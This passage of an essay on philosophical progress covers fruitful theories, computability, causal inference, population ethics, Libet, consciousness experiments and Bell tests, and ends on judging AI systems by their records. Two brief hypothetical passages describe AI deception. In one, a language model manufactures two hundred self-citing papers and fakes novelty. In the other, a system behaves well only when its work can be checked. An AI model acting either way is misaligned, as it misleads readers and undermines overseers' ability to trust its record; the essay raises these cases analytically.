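Defenders reply that the search was worthwhile even though nobody found an agreed definition. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2016) says it enriched epistemology with ideas such as truth-tracking, which is roughly Nozick's condition, and safety, which requires that a belief could not easily have been false. Some of these ideas also helped with other problems. Nozick used his condition to explain why sceptical arguments are so hard to answer. If you were a brain in a vat, you would still believe that you weren't, so on his account you don't know that you aren't.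 This is less impressive than predicting the return of Halley's comet, since Nozick presented the condition and applied it to scepticism in the same chapter, and presumably had both in mind.

Goldman's later theory, reliabilism, is a better example for the defence. It holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. As a theory of justification, it covers much more than Gettier's cases. Its rival, internalism, ties justification to what is in the believer's mind. Grundmann regards both as progressive programmes because each has made headway with its own problems.

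Timothy Williamson gave up the hard core. He uses knowledge to explain justification instead of defining knowledge in terms of justification. As Comesaña notes, Williamson holds that a belief is genuinely justified only if it is knowledge, so Gettier's cases cannot arise. In *Where Did It Come From?*, Williamson (2022) describes how philosophers are extending his approach in ways he considers promising. He may be right, but he founded the programme and so is not the best judge of its prospects.

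The critics are largely right about the search for a definition, and the defenders about its by-products, though these have had less effect outside philosophy than the idea of possible worlds. Computer scientists generally describe what each machine in a network "knows" using a possible-worlds definition from the 1960s, which doesn't need a fourth condition. On this definition, a machine knows whatever is true in every situation compatible with its information.

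### Fertile falsehoods and late verdicts

That definition is also a fertile falsehood when applied to people. The theorems of mathematics are true in every possible world, so anyone who knew whatever is true in all the worlds compatible with her information would know every theorem, and nobody does. Similarly, in science, Sadi Carnot worked out the limits on the efficiency of steam engines in 1824 while thinking of heat as a fluid. Heat is not a fluid, but physicists still use his central result.

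Rival theories can also be fruitful at the same time. Internalism and reliabilism cannot both be the right account of justification, but Grundmann considers both progressive and adds that this need not show which is true, or even which is better. Fruitfulness is stronger evidence that a theory is worth working on than that it is true, and Laudan's idea of pursuit requires only the former.

Even that evidence often arrives late. If the Earth moves round the Sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Astronomers first detected the shift in 1838, almost three centuries after Copernicus published his theory. Kuhn observes that the theory was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Johannes Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Kepler would not have revised the theory if he had first waited for it to prove more accurate.

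Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, so a verdict on one is never final. Paul Feyerabend objected that if it is reasonable to wait for a recovery, it may always be reasonable to wait a little longer. A new essay has no record to judge yet, and philosophers can be slow to take up good ideas. A reader can at least try the essay's thesis on a problem of her own that it doesn't mention.

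### Citations and independent users

Citation counts measure how much attention a piece of work gets, which is different from how fruitful it is. For example, Grundmann cites Eric Dietrich's claim that philosophy has made no progress in order to reject it, but the citation still adds to Dietrich's count.

Mark Pinder suggests that uptake can be part of what makes a concept fruitful, since researchers who share concepts can work together more easily. Koch, in *Carnapian Explications, Experimental Philosophy, and Fruitful Concepts*, replies that this confuses two kinds of success. A concept succeeds theoretically if people would learn more by using it, and practically if they do use it. Fashion, prejudice and power affect which concepts people use. In a racist community, a racist concept might spread more easily than a neutral one, and on Pinder's view this would count in favour of its fruitfulness.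 Koch accepts that uptake can be a sign of fruitfulness when a research community works well. This is the better view, but it means we have to know whether a community works well before we can treat its uptake of a concept as evidence of fruitfulness.

AI systems weaken the evidence from follow-up work much further. When two hundred papers by different people developed a philosopher's idea, they at least showed that many people had thought it worth months of their time. A language model can propose a theory and then write two hundred papers of objections, replies and applications that cite each other, for the price of the computing. It can also fake novelty by first working out which problems the theory can solve and then presenting them as problems the theory was not built for. A reader who sees only the finished papers cannot tell. To rule this out, someone other than the system's developer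 would have to choose the problems.

Independent users are harder to fake. An engineer who uses a logic to check a chip design had her problem before she heard of the logic, and any fault it misses costs her company money. To get thousands of such users, a developer would have to offer something that works or deceive people who have good reasons to notice. But the users must be independent. A thousand copies of one model adopting that model's theory add very little evidence, and philosophers who build on each other's results without checking them add little more.

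Even independent users can tell us only whether an idea serves their purposes. A hospital ethics committee might adopt an essay's moral distinctions because they settle its disputes quickly, but mistaken distinctions might do that just as well.

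## Questions that became mathematics or science

In a 1912 passage reprinted in Oklahoma State University's *What Is Philosophy?*, Bertrand Russell admitted that philosophers cannot list results as a mathematician or a mineralogist can. Part of his explanation was that "as soon as definite knowledge concerning any subject becomes possible", people stop calling the subject philosophy and treat it as a separate science. His example was astronomy. More recently, engineers have used a logic of possible worlds to check chip designs, and they don't usually think of their work as philosophy.

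If Russell was right, a question's graduation from philosophy could serve as a test of progress. A question graduates when people adopt a precise version of it and settle that version by shared methods, usually under another name. This typically begins with a notion that people use but can't define. Several people propose precise versions, and somebody finds a reason to prefer one or proves that the differences between the versions don't matter. Researchers can then work on the precise version without first arguing about what it means.

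### Calculation by rule

The clearest example concerns calculation. In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called the decision problem the main problem of mathematical logic. The problem was to find an "effective" method for deciding whether any given formula of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", is provable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that an effective method consists of finitely many exact instructions and gives the answer after finitely many steps. A person could carry it out with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example.

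This informal description would have been enough if someone had found the method, because everyone could have seen that it was effective. But to prove that no such method exists, logicians needed an exact definition of "effective method" so that they could rule out every possible one, including those nobody had thought of.

One early candidate was the class of primitive recursive functions, which start from very simple functions and use a restricted kind of step-by-step definition. It failed in 1928, when Ackermann described a function that a person could calculate by rule but that is not primitive recursive. In the 1930s logicians proposed broader definitions, which look very different from each other even when applied to 2 + 1:

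- Kurt Gödel's recursive functions use equations. From x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1, we get 2 + 1 = (2 + 0) + 1 = 3.
- Alonzo Church and his student Stephen Kleene used repeated substitution, in a system called the lambda calculus. It represents the number 2 as "do f twice" and 1 as "do f once". Doing one and then the other does f three times.
- Alan Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes on a tape of squares, following a finite table of instructions. Given two strokes, a blank and one more stroke, it fills in the blank, moves to the end and erases the last stroke. Three strokes remain.

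Church and Kleene proved that the first two definitions pick out the same functions of positive integers, and Turing proved that his machines compute these functions and no others. Such proofs work by translating one definition into another. For example, a Turing machine can carry out the substitutions of the lambda calculus one at a time.

When Church proposed that his definition captured effective calculability, Gödel called the idea "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Gödel also doubted that his own definition covered every effectively calculable function. According to Kleene, Gödel accepted Church's claim only after Turing's paper appeared.

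Turing considered what a human "computer", a clerk who did calculations for a living, could do (reprinted in Epstein and Carnielli 1989, *Turing and Post on Computability*). The clerk can write on a strip of squares instead of a sheet of paper. She uses only finitely many symbols, because with infinitely many, some would be too similar to tell apart. She can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. For instance, nobody can see immediately whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. The squares she looks at next must be within some fixed distance of the last ones. What she does depends only on the symbols in front of her and her state of mind, and only finitely many states of mind matter. A Turing machine can imitate anyone with these limits, step by step.

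Turing argued that a clerk doing a calculation could stop after every step and leave herself a note explaining how to continue. The note would do the same job as her state of mind, and a machine can follow notes, so it would not matter if the state of mind itself were too rich for a machine to imitate.

Church and Turing each proved in 1936 that no procedure of the kind they had defined solves the decision problem. If their definitions capture effective calculation, the method Hilbert wanted does not exist.

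### What the evidence for Turing's analysis leaves open

Agreement between these definitions of computability is better evidence than agreement between philosophers usually is, because anyone can check the proofs that the definitions are equivalent. But the definitions were not developed fully independently. Gödel lectured in 1934 at Princeton, where Church worked, and Kleene was Church's student. Emil Post reached almost the same analysis as Turing without knowing of his work, but he did know of Church's. The logician Georg Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error that all the definitions share. Turing's argument is the best answer, because it starts from the person calculating and not from another formal system.

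The claim is also easy to refute if it is false, because a single function that someone can calculate by rule but no Turing machine can compute would be enough. Ackermann's function refuted the earlier definition in the same way. In ninety years, logicians have not found a counterexample that their colleagues accept.

Several of them, including Gödel, also changed their minds, which is hard to explain by bias towards what they already believed. Hilbert and Ackermann wrote in 1928 that they expected a computational treatment of logical formulae to be possible, but they removed the sentence from their 1938 edition. A year later, Hilbert and Paul Bernays published their own proof that the decision problem is unsolvable.

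Turing still thought that all arguments for his claim were "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". Half of it is easy to prove, because a person could follow a Turing machine's table and so calculate whatever the machine computes. The other half, that a machine can compute whatever a person can calculate by rule, depends on Turing's description of the clerk. Gödel later objected that the mind is "constantly developing", so the number of its states might grow without limit. Other logicians have derived the claim from axioms about calculation, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, these derivations convince only people who already accept that the axioms describe calculation correctly. Post called the claim a working hypothesis and criticised Church for presenting it as a definition, because he thought this hid the need to keep testing it.

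The claim is also about clerks, not every possible machine. An imaginary machine that completed each step in half the time of the previous one could finish infinitely many steps in a finite time, and so solve problems that no Turing machine can. Whether the laws of physics allow any machine to solve such problems is a separate question.

Computer scientists have had less success with *feasible* calculation, which means calculation that someone could finish with realistic resources. Since the work of Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds in 1965, they have usually counted a problem as feasible if it is in the class P, meaning that a program can solve it in polynomial time. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) reruns Turing's argument with a clerk who has only a feasible amount of paper and time. The result is a Turing machine with a feasible time limit,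 but the argument does not show that this limit is polynomial.

Ladha and colleagues doubt that philosophical argument alone could fill the gap. If the clerk may toss coins, the same reasoning leads to a class called BPP, and nobody has proved whether BPP is larger than P. An argument precise enough to single out P would have to settle that problem. Complexity theory has flourished anyway, so researchers can build a successful science on a definition they find useful, even if no one has shown that it captures the original notion.

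### Causes and minds

Philosophers have discussed how to infer causes from observations since David Hume in the eighteenth century. A correlation between two variables does not show which one causes the other. But Carnegie Mellon University's philosophy department explains on its web page that correlations among three or more variables can reveal some causal relationships, given plausible assumptions.

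Suppose it rains on half of all days, a sprinkler independently runs on half of all days, and either makes the lawn wet. Rain is equally likely whether or not the sprinkler runs. But on days when the lawn is wet, it has always rained if the sprinkler is off, and only half the time if the sprinkler is on. So rain and the sprinkler are unrelated overall but related once we know that the lawn is wet. If the wet lawn caused both of the others, or were a link in a causal chain between them, we would expect them to be related overall but unrelated once we knew whether the lawn was wet. A computer can therefore work out from the data alone that causation runs from rain and the sprinkler to the lawn.

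The inference assumes, in this simple case, that no unmeasured factor influences two of the variables and that effects do not cancel out exactly. If a drug raised blood pressure in one way and lowered it equally in another, the drug and blood pressure would appear unrelated in the data. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines developed methods of this kind in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* while working in a philosophy department, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed closely related ones. Glymour writes that the theory and related ideas have become a subfield of computer science, with contributions from others "far deeper than mine".

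Russell's account fits this case only loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the field to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, so philosophers joined a science that already existed. Hume's question about the nature of causation also remains open. People can use the same algorithm whether they think causes make their effects happen or think causation is only a regular pattern. Even on inference, Spirtes's *Introduction to Causal Inference* (2010) describes the new methods as "partial solutions".

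Psychology grew out of philosophy and became a separate science. In 1786 Immanuel Kant denied that the study of the mind could be a proper science, partly because he thought mathematics did not apply to it. In the 1860s the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders gave people a mild shock on one foot and asked them to respond with the hand on the same side. They responded about a fifteenth of a second later when they didn't know in advance which foot it would be, and he inferred that identifying the side and choosing the hand took that long. In 1879 Wilhelm Wundt, a professor of philosophy, founded a laboratory for such experiments in Leipzig, and psychologists later formed their own departments.

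But a dualist, who thinks the mind is not physical, can accept all of Donders's measurements. *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* likewise says that psychology and neuroscience in general have left the problem of how mind and body are related wide open. Chalmers suggests that physics has challenged dualists more, because if every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, it is hard to see what a non-physical mind could do.

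### Impossibility theorems

Formal work can also help with questions that stay in philosophy, by proving that several attractive principles cannot all be true. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about voting rules is the best-known result of this kind. Population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, has several. Derek Parfit hoped to find a theory that would satisfy all of our firm convictions about such outcomes. In 1989 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, building on Parfit's own arguments, showed that no theory can meet these conditions:

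1. If one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.
2. An outcome becomes better if everyone in it gains and we also add people whose lives are worth living.
3. If two populations are the same size, and one has more total welfare and shares it equally while the other does not, the first is better.
4. There could be a population of very happy people that is better than any number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

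To see why, let 0 be the level at which a life stops being worth living, and compare three populations.

| Population | People and their welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| B | 1,000 at 101 and 1,000,000 at 1 | 1,101,000 | 1.1 |
| C | 1,001,000 at 1.2 | 1,201,200 | 1.2 |

B is better than A by the second condition, and C is better than B by the third. C is therefore better than A by the first, although everyone in C has a life barely worth living. The same steps work for any happy population given enough extra people, so the fourth condition fails. Parfit called this result the Repugnant Conclusion.

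Weakening the conditions slightly does not avoid the problem, because the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved further impossibility theorems from much weaker ones. One of his conditions requires only that there be some number of lives full of suffering such that adding them is never better than adding people whose lives are worth living, no matter how many such people are added.

These theorems are useful to someone reading a new essay. If its author claims that a theory meets all four of Ng's conditions, the reader knows there is a mistake before she finds it, as a physicist does with a design for a perpetual motion machine. She can't learn from the theorem which condition to give up. Philosophers who want to maximise total welfare reject the fourth and accept that C is better than A. Those who want to maximise average welfare reject the second, because the average falls from 100 to 1.1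 between A and B. A few reject the first. All of them can also question whether a single number can represent how well a life goes.

Chalmers thinks formal results usually lead to a philosophical conclusion only with further premises that opponents can deny. He finds exceptions mainly where the question was already formal, as when Gödel's incompleteness theorem damaged the view that mathematics is only the manipulation of symbols. Formal results produce consensus much less often in ethics.

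### Graduation as a test

Stoljar's successor problems stay in philosophy under the old name. With causation and the mind, however, other departments took up the new problems while philosophy kept the old ones. Even where a question does leave philosophy, it is incomplete to explain this, as Russell does, by saying that questions leave once people can answer them. Chalmers observes that this implies the remaining questions will be unanswered but doesn't explain why these questions remained. Unless that is luck, something about them must make them harder to settle.

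The record of philosophical questions that became mathematics or science is also biased, because people remember the attempts that worked. Around 1300, Ramon Llull designed devices made of rotating discs to answer questions, and he hoped to extend his method to the attributes of God and the nature of the soul. Gottfried Leibniz hoped that people who disagreed about metaphysics or ethics would one day calculate who was right. Historians of computing remember both men as pioneers, but ethics never became a field of calculation. To estimate how often attempts to make a vague notion precise succeed, we would need a list of attempts drawn up before their outcomes were known, including those that nobody followed up. Without such a list, we can infer little from Turing's success about whether the next formal definition of moral truth will succeed.

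Some questions appear to have become science when they have not. In the nineteenth century, phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull, had societies, journals and a shared method. A shared method is evidence that a question has become science only if the method would expose a false theory.

Glymour would apply a similar standard to whole departments. In a manifesto quoted in the forum post *philosophy that can be taken seriously by computer*, he argues that a university could do without philosophers who have "no influence except among themselves". This is a poor way to judge philosophy, though it has some appeal as a rule for universities with little money. About 250 years passed between Leibniz's idea of settling disputes by calculation and an exact account of what calculation is, and for most of that time the idea would have failed Glymour's test. The test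 also cannot distinguish a worthless essay on free will from the best work on the subject so far, because no theory of free will has produced a science.

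## Testing philosophical theories against observations

Observations can count against a philosophical theory even if no science has taken over its subject. But a theory of free will or perception rarely implies anything by itself about what happens in a laboratory. As with Newton's laws, deriving a prediction requires linking assumptions, such as that a certain brain signal marks the moment of decision. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but logic alone doesn't show which.

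The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a failed prediction in physics doesn't show which of the assumptions behind it is false. In 1951 Quine extended the point to everything people believe, including mathematics and logic, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine problem. In practice, people blame whatever they trusted less. Suppose a philosopher is 90% confident of a theory T and, independently, 60% confident of an auxiliary assumption A. The prediction cannot fail if both are true, and it is equally likely to fail in every other case. After a failure, her confidence in T should fall only to 78%, while her confidence in A should fall to 13%. A colleague who began with the two numbers reversed should nearly abandon T and keep A, and both would have reasoned correctly from the same experiment.

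### Molyneux's question

In 1688 William Molyneux, an Irish politician, asked John Locke about a man born blind who can tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If the man gained his sight, could he tell which was which just by looking? Molyneux and Locke both thought he could not. *Investigating what felt shapes look like* explains the usual reading, that the question is about whether sight and touch share a spatial structure. The man has had no chance to learn how shapes look, so he could recognise them immediately only if the two senses present shapes in a similar way.

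*The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt* (Held, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2011) tested this on five patients aged 8 to 17, soon after surgery for blindness from birth. The test used 20 pairs of simple solid shapes from a children's set, large enough for people with poor eyesight and shown on a plain white background. The patients looked at or felt one shape, then tried to pick it out from a pair. When they saw both the sample and the pair, they were right 92% of the time. When they felt the sample and had to find it by sight, they were right only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But they learned quickly. In a later test, children could recognise by sight what they had touched about 80% of the time, according to Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See*.

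The result fits Locke's answer, but the philosopher John Schwenkler objected that the patients may not yet have been seeing shapes in the relevant sense. *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* explains that they could have matched one seen object to another by simple features, such as the number of lines. They may also have been poor at seeing depth, which would make a solid cube hard to recognise. Schwenkler and others therefore discussed repeating the test with raised line drawings, which are flat enough that depth matters less.

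Even a perfect test of newly sighted people would not settle whether people are born with concepts of shape. Schwenkler (2015), in *Multimodal Theories of Recognition and Their Relation to Molyneux's Question*, agrees with the psychologist Nicholas Altieri that the innate-concept view predicts success only if we also assume that the senses share a code from birth or that the brain automatically translates between them. If newly sighted people fail, defenders of the view can drop that assumption and keep the innate concepts.

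### Libet's experiment and free will

In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to flick a wrist whenever they felt like it, while watching a dot move quickly round a clock face. They then reported where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. On average they placed the urge about 0.2 seconds before the movement. But a slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain, called the readiness potential, had begun about 0.55 seconds before the movement. Many people concluded that the brain decides before we do, and that conscious decisions therefore don't cause our actions.

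That conclusion requires the linking assumption that the build-up begins when the brain decides. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed a model without it. In their model, activity x in the brain's motor system changes in each short interval Δt by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt.

Here I is a weak constant push towards moving, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, and cξ is random noise. The person moves when x happens to cross a threshold. Researchers measure the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging them. Every recording they select ends in a crossing, so the average rises towards the end, even though no decision took place when the rise began. Similarly, if we lined up records of a river's level before many floods and averaged them, we would see a smooth rise, even though no flood was yet certain on the first day.

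The model also led to a new prediction. If an unexpected sound signals people to press a button, they should respond fastest when their brain activity happens to be near the threshold. Fast responses should therefore follow a slow build-up that began before the sound, even though people were not preparing to move. *Free Will and Neuroscience* (2016) reports that a second experiment confirmed this. On Schurger's account, the decision comes about 0.15 seconds before the movement. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* notes that this is close to when people report becoming aware of the decision.

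Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, found that brain activity became more uniform from trial to trial before people chose to act than before they acted on instruction. To reproduce this with the model, they had to add the assumption that the noise shrinks before a chosen action. According to the 2025 paper *Probing for intentions*, researchers still dispute what the readiness potential reflects.

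Schurger's work therefore gives us good reason to stop using Libet's result as an argument against free will, but it is not evidence that we have free will. Philosophers who think determinism rules out freedom can argue for that without the readiness potential, and compatibilists had little reason to worry about Libet's result because they already accept that earlier events cause decisions.

### Two theories of consciousness

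Researchers can limit later excuses by agreeing in advance what would count as failure. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known attempt, by the Cogitate Consortium. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we are conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts information about it widely. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a system's ability to influence itself as a whole, and its supporters expect to find this mainly towards the back of the brain.

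Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment, and neutral teams ran it on 256 people. Participants watched clear images of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds while looking out for occasional targets. The researchers used brain scanners on 120 people and magnetic sensors on 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their brains.

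| | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the image? | Prediction: the prefrontal cortex carries it. Result: yes for the type of image, mostly no for its orientation | Prediction: the back of the brain carries the most. Result: yes |
| How long does activity last? | Prediction: one burst when the image appears and another when it disappears. Result: only the first | Prediction: as long as the image is visible. Result: yes, though information about orientation faded |
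| Which areas synchronise? | Prediction: the prefrontal cortex and visual areas, briefly. Result: no on the agreed measure, yes on an exploratory one | Prediction: areas at the back, for as long as the image is visible. Result: only briefly |

The clearest failure for workspace theory was the missing second burst. When a blank screen replaces an image, the viewer's experience changes, so the workspace should update. But in the agreed analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded both bursts. The theory's defenders replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'* that the first burst had confirmed a key prediction, and that an experiment with only visible images could not test their most central claims, about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. They are right about the experiment's limits, but the theory's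 leaders had agreed beforehand that the absence of the bursts would challenge the theory.

Integrated information theory failed most clearly in its prediction of lasting synchrony, which wasn't found. Its supporters replied that there were only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and that they may have predicted synchrony at the wrong frequency. The point about electrodes is reasonable, since Ferrante and colleagues also mention the shortage, although the magnetic recordings didn't show lasting synchrony either. Proposing a different frequency changes the prediction after the result is known.

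Both camps could make such replies because the experiment tested only the theories' claims about where and when brain activity should occur. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists can revise these claims and keep the mathematical or computational core. In a paper described in Highfield's *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (2026), the neuroscientists Adrian Owen and Melvyn Goodale complain that negative findings are treated as mere "implementation problems". The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Scientific American (*Where does consciousness come from?*) that nobody had expected a single experiment to refute a theory. He hoped the experiment would change the wider community's views more than those of the theories' supporters.

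Rival theories can also make the same prediction. The psychologist Joel Snyder told The New York Times (2025) that other theories could have generated the same predictions. For example, *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) points out that some theories on which consciousness requires a representation of one's own mental state also predict visual content in the prefrontal cortex. The missing information about orientation counts against them too. A more distinctive prediction would make a better test. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026) describes a planned test of such a prediction from integrated information theory, which implies that differences in the connections between neurons should distort perceived space even where the neurons are inactive.

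### Bell's theorem

Albert Einstein thought that particles have definite properties before anyone measures them and that nothing done to one particle can instantly affect another far away. Together these ideas are called local realism. In 1964 the physicist John Bell showed that they conflict with predictions of quantum mechanics, so experiments could test them.

A later version of his argument is simple. A source sends one particle to each of two distant laboratories. Each laboratory makes one of two measurements, chosen at random, and gets +1 or −1. If local realism is true, each pair of particles already has answers to all four possible measurements: A and A′ in the first laboratory, and B and B′ in the second. Consider

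AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The whole expression is therefore 2 or −2 for every pair. Nobody can make all four measurements on one pair, but the four averages over many pairs, combined in the same way, must give a number between −2 and 2. Quantum mechanics allows values up to 2√2, or about 2.83.

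Alain Aspect and colleagues measured 2.70 in 1982. Defenders of local realism could still blame a linking assumption. Perhaps the detectors missed particles unlike the ones they caught, or a signal had passed between the two sides. In 2015 a team in Delft ruled out both explanations at once, using electrons 1.3 kilometres apart, and measured 2.42. Their result came from only 245 trials, but two other groups soon obtained much stronger statistical evidence with photons.

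Hardly any physicist now defends local realism. Bell's argument is effective because it needs few linking assumptions and makes them explicit, so experimenters could remove them one at a time. But even these tests don't show what to believe instead. They are compatible with David Bohm's theory, in which particles have definite positions and influence each other instantly, and with the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in a different branch of the universe. A few physicists keep local realism by denying that the choice of measurement is independent of the particles' properties.

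Experiments rarely refute a philosophical position completely. More often, they undermine one argument for it or one assumption linking it to experimental results. This still helps readers judge a new essay. If the essay cites Libet to show that the brain decides before we do, they know that this step needs more support, whatever they think about free will.

### Experimental philosophy

Philosophers often claim that something is intuitive, and researchers can test such claims by asking people. Experimental philosophers mainly do this, though *Estimating the reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, by Cova, Strickland and colleagues, defines the field more broadly as the use of empirical methods to test key premises of philosophical arguments. In a well-known 2003 study, Joshua Knobe described a company chairman who approves a plan only to make money and doesn't care how it affects the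 environment. When the plan would harm the environment, 82% of participants said the chairman harmed it intentionally, but when the plan would help the environment, only 23% said he helped it intentionally.

Cova and colleagues organised 20 teams to repeat 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015. For almost every year, they took the most cited paper and two chosen at random. The teams judged that they had replicated 31 of the 40 results (77.5%). Of the 37 studies that originally reported a statistically significant effect, 29 (78.4%) produced one again in the same direction. On the strictest test, which compared effect sizes, 24 of 34 (70.6%) succeeded. A similar project in psychology had success rates of 36% to 47%.

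The overall rate combines kinds of study that replicated at very different rates. Studies that changed the content of a story, as Knobe's did, replicated 90.3% of the time. The rate was only 25% for studies of how a story was presented and 25% for studies comparing groups of people, though there were only four of each. A claim that an intuition varies between cultures therefore needs more evidence than one published result. Even a real effect can be too small to support the philosophical conclusion. In one study, making a crime more emotionally disturbing raised the share of people who held the agent responsible from 23% to 64%, but a later analysis of several replications found that emotion explained only about 1% of the variation in answers.

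A reliable finding about intuitions can refute an author's claim that everyone shares hers. It can also give us reason to distrust an intuition by showing that it depends on something irrelevant. For example, philosophers' judgements about trolley cases depend on the order in which they see the cases. People's judgements are direct evidence of what an ordinary word such as "intentionally" means, because their use of the word helps to give it its meaning. They are much weaker evidence about whether it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge, because even if 90% of people thought it was, they could all be mistaken, and a change in opinion would not make the act right.

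### Moral principles

No observation could settle, to the satisfaction of both sides, whether we should maximise total or average welfare. Two philosophers can agree about how many people a policy will create and how happy those people will be, and still disagree about whether to adopt it. Some metaphysical questions are similar, such as whether numbers exist, though Quine thought the success of physics, which relies on numbers, is evidence that they do.

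Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that moral principles can't be tested against observations in the way scientific ones can. When a physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton", the proton helps explain what she sees. But if someone sees children set fire to a cat and thinks "that's wrong", his upbringing and psychology can explain his reaction, whether or not the act is wrong.

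Nicholas Sturgeon disagreed with Harman and thought that moral facts do explain things we observe. Historians, for example, explain some of what Hitler did by his depravity, and Sturgeon argued that Hitler would not have done those things if he had not been depraved. Harman's supporters can reply that Hitler's beliefs and desires explain his actions just as well, and that we call him depraved because he had them. Sturgeon replies to this kind of objection that we can't assume the moral facts are anything beyond such beliefs and desires. The two sides therefore disagree about what the observations are evidence for, and more observations of the same kind would not help resolve this.

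In *The Moral Landscape* (2010), Sam Harris argues that science can answer moral questions because morality is about the well-being of conscious creatures. Scientists can study what makes people better off, but no measurement of well-being supports the claim that nothing else matters morally. That claim is an assumption that links the measurements to moral conclusions.

Observations can still bear on the premises of a moral argument. The essay that denied objective moral truth relied on the premise that well-informed people disagree about morality. If long-term studies found that people's moral views grew much closer as they learned more, the essay's author would need a new argument, though the conclusion could still be true.

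## Judging a system by its record on checkable questions

A reader who can't check the answer to a moral question can still check the record of whoever gave it. Most people who believe that the Sun is about 150 million kilometres away have never done the calculation. They trust astronomers, partly because astronomers predict eclipses correctly. This kind of process evaluation might also help readers judge an essay whose conclusion nobody can check.

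In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith uses a string theory textbook to illustrate the difference between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. A reader could try to follow the book's claims, or could rely on the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it. Most real judgements mix the two. A detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts he could invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, he could invent it easily, so the story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a philosophy essay full of precise distinctions used to be good evidence that its author had thought hard, because few people could write one otherwise.

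For AI systems, Carlsmith treats process evaluation as a question about generalisation. Suppose researchers can check answers to physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not level 3. They can train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3. This inference fails if the system deliberately behaves well only when people can check its work. Philosophy also has very few problems at levels 1 and 2, so the record has to come mostly from other subjects.

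### Shulman's proposal

Under Carl Shulman's plan, which Bentham's Bulldog described in July 2026, developers would train several superintelligent AI systems with different epistemic constitutions. The systems might differ, for example, in how far they prefer simple theories to ones that fit the data better. Researchers would then compare their records on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. Forecasts are easy to score, for instance by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). A forecast of 80% then gets a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. People would put the uncheckable questions to the system with the best record, or to a mixture of the best few, and trust the answers.

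This plan doesn't require anyone to recognise good philosophy, which is an advantage over the escalating ladder. But it relies on the strong assumption that habits of reasoning that succeed on checkable questions also succeed on uncheckable ones.

Skill at reasoning about checkable questions seems to carry over to some questions that can't be checked. Nobody can verify that the universe is billions of years old and did not appear five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories. But people who reason well about checkable questions reject the five-minute theory, presumably for good reasons. Bentham's Bulldog adds that humans were never selected for solving Newcomb's problem, but they evolved a general ability to reason that they can apply to it.

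How well the plan works depends on how strongly the two abilities are correlated. Suppose there are twenty candidate systems, both abilities follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is r. The system with the best checkable record will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean on that record, so its expected philosophical ability is about 1.9r standard deviations above the mean. That is better than roughly 82% of candidates if r is 0.5, but only about 57% if r is 0.1. Both percentages are relative to the other candidates, so the chosen system may still be bad at philosophy.

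Researchers could measure r between two checkable subjects by checking whether the constitutions that do best in mathematics also do best in forecasting. They can't measure it for philosophy without an independent way to grade philosophical answers.

### Objections to the premise

In an earlier online exchange, Shulman expected AI to extend the self-correcting methods of science and prediction markets to philosophy. Wei Dai doubted this. He replied that we understand how science works much better than how philosophy does, and that their methods look different, so it would be surprising if the same AI techniques worked equally well for both. For example, we can explain why a controlled experiment exposes a mistaken theory of disease, but nobody has a comparable explanation of why some philosophers get things right, if they do.

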